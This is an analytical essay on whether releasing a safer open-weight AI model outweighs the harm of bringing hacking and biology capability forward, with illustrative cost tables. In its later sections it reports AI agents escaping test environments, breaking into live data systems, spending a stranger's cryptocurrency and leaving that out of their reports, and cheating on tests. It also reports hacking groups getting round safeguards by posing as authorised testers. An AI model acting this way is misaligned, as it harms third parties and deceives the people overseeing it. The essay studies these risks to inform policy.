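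Distillation probably shortens open models' lag behind closed models, perhaps by months, but the evidence does not suggest that it alone sets their pace. It may matter less for hacking than for general ability, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both became better at hacking through further training on tasks.

### What an extra safe model changes if rivals depend on distillation

If rivals do depend on distillation, the effect of a safe release depends on which other teacher models they can use. Suppose a safe developer publishes a model that scores 345 on the Artificial Analysis index, between the best open model's 337 and the best closed one's 368. Rivals who can still query the closed model have little reason to learn from a weaker one, so later open models arrive at about the same time as they would have without the release. The release still gives attackers early access to a model that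 scores 345.

The same release matters more if closed developers manage to block distillation. Axios reports that Kratsios expects better detection to make it harder for foreign companies to sustain what they built through distillation. Rivals would then improve more slowly, and an equally capable open model might take much longer to appear without the safe release. The release would therefore bring that level of capability forward by more time than past intervals suggest. It would also partly undo the slowdown, because the safe model would become the best model rivals could distill from.

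A safe open model that scored 368 would give rivals as good a teacher as the best closed model, and they could see its full reasoning and use it without the risk of having their accounts banned. Some of its safe behaviour might pass to models trained on its answers, but a rival that didn't want its refusals could delete them from the training data first.

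## Weighing earlier misuse against safer everyday use

When a release makes a capability freely available six weeks early, attackers can use it six weeks sooner and defenders have six fewer weeks to prepare. The objection's fourth premise is that this does harm. Its fifth is that the people who strip safeguards from models are not the users whom a safer default would protect. Even if both are true, the release could still be worthwhile if the gain to everyone else outweighs the harm.

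### What defenders do with extra time

Mozilla's work on the Firefox browser illustrates the value of a head start. Mozilla had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to trusted defenders, and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, or 30 a month. If anyone could have downloaded an equally capable model on 1 April, attackers could have searched the same code before Mozilla had finished.

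GLM-5.3, the first open model known to come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. If releasing a safe open model had brought GLM-5.3 forward by six weeks, Mozilla would still have had about three and a half months, and it did more than a year's worth of fixing in the first month. For an organisation with early access, the last weeks of a head start are probably much less valuable than the first.

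Many software projects had no such access. The flaws that Z.ai reported finding in August were in 269 projects, and some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Their maintainers still had a lot to fix, and six weeks could matter to them.

Defenders have little time to react once an attack method is public. In the first half of 2026, 88 per cent of the attacks that the security company CrowdStrike (2026) saw on flaws with published demonstration code came within 48 hours of the code's release. Most useful preparation therefore has to happen earlier.

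How much preparation time defenders lose when a safe open model is released also depends on how it compares with the best closed models. If it is slightly more capable than its open rivals but months behind the best closed models, some defenders have already been working with tools of that strength. A safe open model that matched the best closed models would give attackers and defenders the capability on the same day.

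Earlier access in biology does harm mostly through the attacks it makes possible, while lost preparation time is a larger part of the harm in cybersecurity. Amodei expects defence against a weaponised virus to take years, and losing six weeks would shorten a five-year programme by only about 2 per cent. But each week of exposure could be far more dangerous than in cybersecurity, because eight billion people can't be protected by sending out a patch.

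### Greenblatt's estimate for biology

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. He stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Most of it comes from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks these models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total implies either an increase nearer 0.3 percentage points or some chance of pandemics much worse than Covid.

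Greenblatt compares a world with such open models to one in which nobody publishes them and closed models have good safeguards. A single release changes much less than that. If a release made this level of biological help available a month and a half earlier, his estimate would imply about 12,500 expected deaths. The release would add none if an equally capable open model already existed.

He thinks that filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, even though an attacker could train some of it back in. That would reduce the 12,500 to about 4,000 to 6,000. Better screening by companies that make DNA to order could remove most of the risk at this level of capability, but it would not be enough once models can help with advanced weapons research.

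We can't learn much from experience about whether the estimate is right. If the added chance of a pandemic is a few in a thousand each year, we should expect several years without one, and such a run would be only slightly more likely if the true figure were ten times lower. It is also unclear when open models reach the threshold. Greenblatt gave a chance of perhaps 35 per cent that OpenAI's o3, used skilfully, was already above it. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its own High level, and the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on several biology tests.

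Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that publishing such models is probably better than not publishing them. Open models help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and the expected share of humanity killed by that and other causes at perhaps 20 per cent, or about 1.6 billion people. To make up for 100,000 deaths, open models need to lower that expected toll by only about one part in 16,000 for each year they are available.

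This makes Greenblatt's conclusion very sensitive to small effects on the larger risk. Open models also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. An increase of one part in 16,000 in that larger risk would be as hard to detect as a decrease. He therefore doesn't campaign for these releases, and he calls publishing such a model a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial body makes the decision. He expects open weights to become harmful overall once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half.

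The benefits Greenblatt describes come from any sufficiently capable open model, whether or not it is safer than its rivals. A release that arrives six weeks early gives both researchers and attackers six extra weeks of access, so the benefits and harms are both smaller than in his comparison. Displacement would be an additional benefit, which he does not estimate.

### Alexander's argument from the closed lead

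Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is also willing to tolerate open models for now. He observes that closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years. If the closed models are well aligned and an open one turns out to be dangerous, people will have had six months to prepare, with warnings and help from the closed models. He expects defence to have the advantage even after that.

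The argument depends on closed models keeping their lead over open ones. A safe open model slightly better than its open rivals would shorten that lead by weeks, but one that matched the best closed models would remove it, at least until the closed laboratories moved ahead again. An open developer who relies on Alexander's reasoning therefore has a reason to stay behind the closed frontier.

For misuse by people, Alexander relies more on how governments behave. He thinks they resist preparing for disasters but react strongly to the first small one. He expects that criminals will use open models for some costly hacks, or a terrorist will use one to kill two people instead of one, and governments will then ban open weights well before anything worse happens. He takes some comfort from the record of bioterrorism, since the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one.

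Alexander identifies the main weakness himself, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no attempted attack between when AI makes attackers twice as effective and when it makes them a thousand times as effective. Going from two to a thousand takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes two months and someone attempts an AI-assisted attack every three years on average, there is about a 61 per cent chance of no attempt, and so no warning, in the 18 months between. But Alexander thinks that AI would also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking would alarm governments first.

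A ban also cannot recall copies already in circulation. If a government bans open releases in June, a model published in May remains available. Without that May release, an equally capable one might have been due in July, and the ban would have prevented it. Someone who expects Alexander's prediction to come true should therefore worry more about releases shortly before a ban, because their effect would be permanent instead of lasting a few weeks.

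### Whether openness helps defenders more

The companies that signed the July 2026 open letter, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI, accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

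In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei agrees with much of the letter but disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, gives biology as an example, and wants the question settled by tests before release. Those tests can measure what a model can do, but the balance between attack and defence also depends on how many defenders will use it and how quickly companies will install the fixes it finds, which the tests can't measure.

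In one clear case of an open model helping in an emergency, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in in July, when American models refused to help. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that the intruders were two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and were looking for information to improve their scores on a security benchmark.

That episode supports the letter, but it also poses a problem for the displacement plan. GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it would discuss an attack. A safer open model with strict refusals might have refused Hugging Face's requests, as the American models did, unless Hugging Face's staff had first removed those refusals. A developer could train the model to refuse less often, but it would then also help more attackers who claim to be defenders.

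According to ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, thinks AI has favoured defenders so far, mainly because they have used it to fix large numbers of bugs. He also expects states to further train open models such as GLM and Kimi for attacks. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe lists ways open models help attackers, including finding unknown flaws "in the shadows" and running long confidence tricks with little human involvement.

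Privacy probably matters more to attackers than to most defenders. A bank's security team can usually get vetted access to a closed model and doesn't mind the provider seeing what it does, while a criminal wants to hide their activity. But vetted programmes reach only some of those who need protection, and a small company or a hospital abroad may have no alternative to an open model. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a release depends on how many defenders depend on open models and whether they have staff who can act on what the model finds.

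### What happened after GLM-5.3

On 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the warning but suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat warrants, citing Kimi K3's weaker results.

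Lambert took a similar view in early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public. He saw little public evidence that much had changed, and thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected more security incidents in that case, but not a sudden change in the level of risk. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, adds that Lambert admitted he had much to learn about cybersecurity and expected a real answer to take years. Lambert also pointed out that public reports link most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models.

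The lack of reports is weak evidence, however, because misuse of open models is harder to trace. A company that runs a closed model can search its records for abuse and publish what it finds, but nobody keeps such records for an open model run on a rented machine.

The best evidence of what GLM-5.3 lets an attacker do came at the end of October. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the corrected code usually becomes public before users receive the update, so an attacker can work out the flaw from the correction. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. They gave the model only the information available when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack.

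For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, GLM-5.3 made a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. For the most recent versions, the model also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

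Earlier in the year, Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model turned eight of them into working attacks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because an attacker needs only one usable fix in each version. Still, turning fixes into working attacks had required a restricted model, and now a model that anyone could download could do it.

The $1,000 excludes most of what the researchers spent. Building a realistic test environment and running early trials cost more than $100,000. They spent about the same amount on Google's Chrome and failed to compromise it. An attacker also has to lure people to the page and use whatever it steals. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. They advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster.

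The experiment used Firefox, which now ships an update every week, so six weeks of earlier access, for example, would give attackers about six more versions to work on.

By then, several critical flaws had become public in what some people called "Black October", including one in GitLab and one in the programming language PHP that became known as PHP2Shell. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier view but says he is nervous about it. He is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for a period in which the software industry must change how it works at great expense.

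Black October is little evidence about open models in particular. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that security researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Still, Black October suggests that defenders were already struggling to keep up with the flaws AI was finding, and an earlier open release would have added to their workload.

Criminals and states do use open models. In June, people on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Researchers quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) found that Chinese state-affiliated hackers had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for mundane tasks and to write advanced malware. Attackers who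 want help with mundane tasks gain little when the open frontier advances, because older models can already do those tasks.

Two reports from early November describe more ambitious operations. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one person using 12 AI agents to target organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack that combined a human operator with an AI agent. These incidents show that AI-assisted attacks already happen, but they count as a harm of open weights only if the attackers used an open model and could not have used a closed one as easily.

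### Who gets around the safeguards

Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), citing a WIRED article, reports that CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups that had carelessly left their AI systems exposed on the web. Between May and August, the groups attacked targets including health care organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. They mostly used Anthropic's closed Claude models, along with open DeepSeek models. All four got around the models' safeguards, often by claiming the work was authorised security testing.

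The fifth premise assumes that attackers who want a model without safeguards will alter the weights. These groups often got help through persuasive prompts alone, and two of them had limited technical skill. A safer open model that resisted such prompts might have slowed them down if it had been their usual choice, so displacement could hinder a few attackers.

A safer model's refusals probably wouldn't stop many of these groups. A group that met a refusal could go back to the DeepSeek model it had used before, which stays available even if ordinary users leave it, or download a copy of the safer model with its safeguards removed. The fifth premise therefore looks mostly true. The groups' preference for Claude is more of a problem for the fourth premise, because an attacker who can already get help from a stronger closed model gains less from a new open one. But Anthropic can ban such users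 once it finds them, and a better open model matters most to those it bans.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. It is illustrative, since nobody has measured most of the inputs.

Cost = months brought forward × extra harm per month from stripped copies

Benefit = months the safe model leads × harm per month from ordinary use of less safe models × share of that use displaced × reduction in harm

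Suppose attackers do 1 unit more harm a month with the new model than they would have done with the open models they already had, and that the release brings the dangerous capability forward by 1.5 months. The release then adds 1.5 units of harm. Suppose also that the safe model leads for two months, that ordinary use of less safe models does 0.5 units of harm a month, and that 40 per cent of this use moves to the safe model, where it does half as much harm. The release then prevents 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 units of harm.

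The harm from earlier misuse is 7.5 times the harm that safer everyday use prevents. For the two to balance, ordinary use of the less safe models would have to do 3.75 units of harm a month instead of 0.5, or nearly four times as much as the stripped copies add.

| Change from the starting case | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Every ordinary user switches and the safe model does no harm | 1.5 | 1.0 |
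| Users who switch stay for 15 months | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Dangerous capability comes only six days early | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stripped copies add 0.1 units a month | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Model matches the closed frontier, five months early, and leads for five months | 5.0 | 0.5 |

With the starting figures for time and harm, even a perfectly safe model that won every user would do more harm than good. A developer can improve the result more by keeping the dangerous capability close to what is already freely available. In the starting case, the release would do more good than harm if it brought that capability forward by less than six days.

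Lambert reports that many people set up an open model once and never replace it, so the benefit could continue long after the safe model has lost its lead, while attackers can move to each better model as it appears. But the same habit slows adoption of the safe model. If its share rose steadily from nothing to 40 per cent over its two months in the lead, its average share would be 20 per cent and the benefit in those months would be only 0.1.

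The row for the closed frontier probably understates the extra harm from the release. It keeps that harm at 1 unit a month, although a model several steps ahead would help attackers more than a model one step ahead.

Greenblatt's estimate for biology is 100,000 deaths a year, or about 8,300 a month. If a release brought biological help of that kind forward by 1.5 months and the other inputs stayed the same, ordinary use of less safe models would have to kill about 31,000 people a month for the release to prevent as many deaths as it caused. No reported harm from everyday use comes close to that. Displacement alone therefore could not justify releasing such a model first, even by a few weeks. If an equally capable open model already existed, the release would add no deaths from biological misuse.

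### Why fast rivals don't settle the matter

If rival open models appear twice as quickly, the release brings the capability forward by half as long, and the safe model leads for half as long. The harm from earlier misuse falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the benefit from safer everyday use falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The net harm also halves, but the harm from misuse is still 7.5 times the benefit.

If rivals will soon catch up, a release matters less, but it doesn't necessarily do more good than harm. A developer who dismisses the harm for this reason should also expect less benefit, unless users stay with the model after it loses its lead.

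The time a safe model leads in general ability can differ from the time by which it brings hacking ability forward when rivals move at different speeds in different fields. A safe model equal to Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in late July, might have led in general ability for 99 days but brought hacking ability forward by only about a month. With the other inputs unchanged, the harm from earlier misuse would be 1 unit and the benefit from safer everyday use about 0.33, so the harm would be three times the benefit instead of 7.5 times.

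### Lasting effects on other developers

The formula counts only the users a model gains. A successful safe release might also lead other developers to make their models safer, an effect that could last for years. In the starting case, the release causes 1.3 units of net harm. It would offset this if it also reduced the harm from ordinary use of other open models by about 4.3 per cent for five years (60 months × 0.5 units × 4.3 per cent ≈ 1.3 units).

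Such an effect would be too small to see in most data, so whether the net effect is positive or negative could depend on something nobody can measure. The nearest example is discouraging, because DeepSeek and Alibaba did not match OpenAI's evaluations when they released models soon after gpt-oss. Since then, Z.ai has delayed releasing one model's weights for safety work, and Moonshot has removed hacking material from another model. These are improvements, but there is no evidence that either company made them because it was losing users to a safer open model. Both were responding to dangers in their own models, at a time when American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese ones.

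Lasting effects could also make the total worse. If the release leads rivals to publish every later model two weeks sooner, each one adds nearly another half unit of harm.

### Harm that nobody intended

Most of the argument so far concerns people who misuse models, but a model can also do damage while carrying out an ordinary task for an honest user. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OpenAI models that were told to look up public data, broke into the live systems that held it, and copied non-public records. In another task, a model ran out of funds, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet, and left this out of its report.

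Open models have similar problems. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 ignored instructions and cheated to get correct answers in Irregular's tests. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) notes researchers' reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment.

Displacement works much better against this kind of harm. An honest user has no reason to remove the training that stops a model from breaking into a database, so the safer behaviour remains after release. If such accidents became common or severe enough, harm from ordinary use could pass the 3.75 units a month needed in the starting case, and the safe release would do more good than harm. This is easier to imagine now that companies give AI agents access to their email, code and payments than it was when people mostly used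 models to answer questions.

But the safe model would have to behave better in practice. Some of the worst incidents so far involved models from OpenAI, which spends heavily on safety, so a developer's good intentions don't justify assuming that harm falls by half. If a more capable model misbehaved half as often as the one it replaced but did three times as much damage each time, harm would rise by half, and each user who switched would add to it. A developer who relies on this argument needs to compare the two models on long, realistic tasks, not just on how often they refuse bad requests.

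### What it costs to hold a model back

Keeping model weights private also has drawbacks. Elizabeth Seger warned against publishing some highly capable models in a 2023 paper with Dreksler and others, but she thinks the best reason to have open models is that they keep power from concentrating in a few hands, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). If a few companies control the only capable models, they decide who may use them and for what. Alexander similarly compares a future without open models to serfdom under corporations.

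Withholding an open model also harms safety in some ways. Researchers outside the large companies can't examine it, and defenders who can't get vetted access to closed models have to manage with weaker tools. Greenblatt notes that AI companies could reduce the harm to research by giving outside safety researchers better access to closed models. They could presumably reduce the harm to defenders by admitting more of them to their vetted programmes.

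The harm from delaying a release, like the harm from releasing, depends on what other developers do. If Moonshot and Z.ai keep publishing strong models, one American company that waits two months does little to concentrate power or deprive researchers. A developer can't consistently claim both that its release would add almost nothing because rivals are about to publish and that the world would lose a great deal if it waited.

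Holding back a release does more harm where the rival models are poor substitutes. Some Western companies refuse to run Chinese models, so they would have to use older open models or a closed service until a trusted developer published something better. Many more would be in that position if the United States banned its companies from using Chinese open models, as officials were reportedly considering in July. Criminals would ignore the ban and keep using Kimi and GLM, so an American release that was no better at hacking or biology would add little to what they already had.
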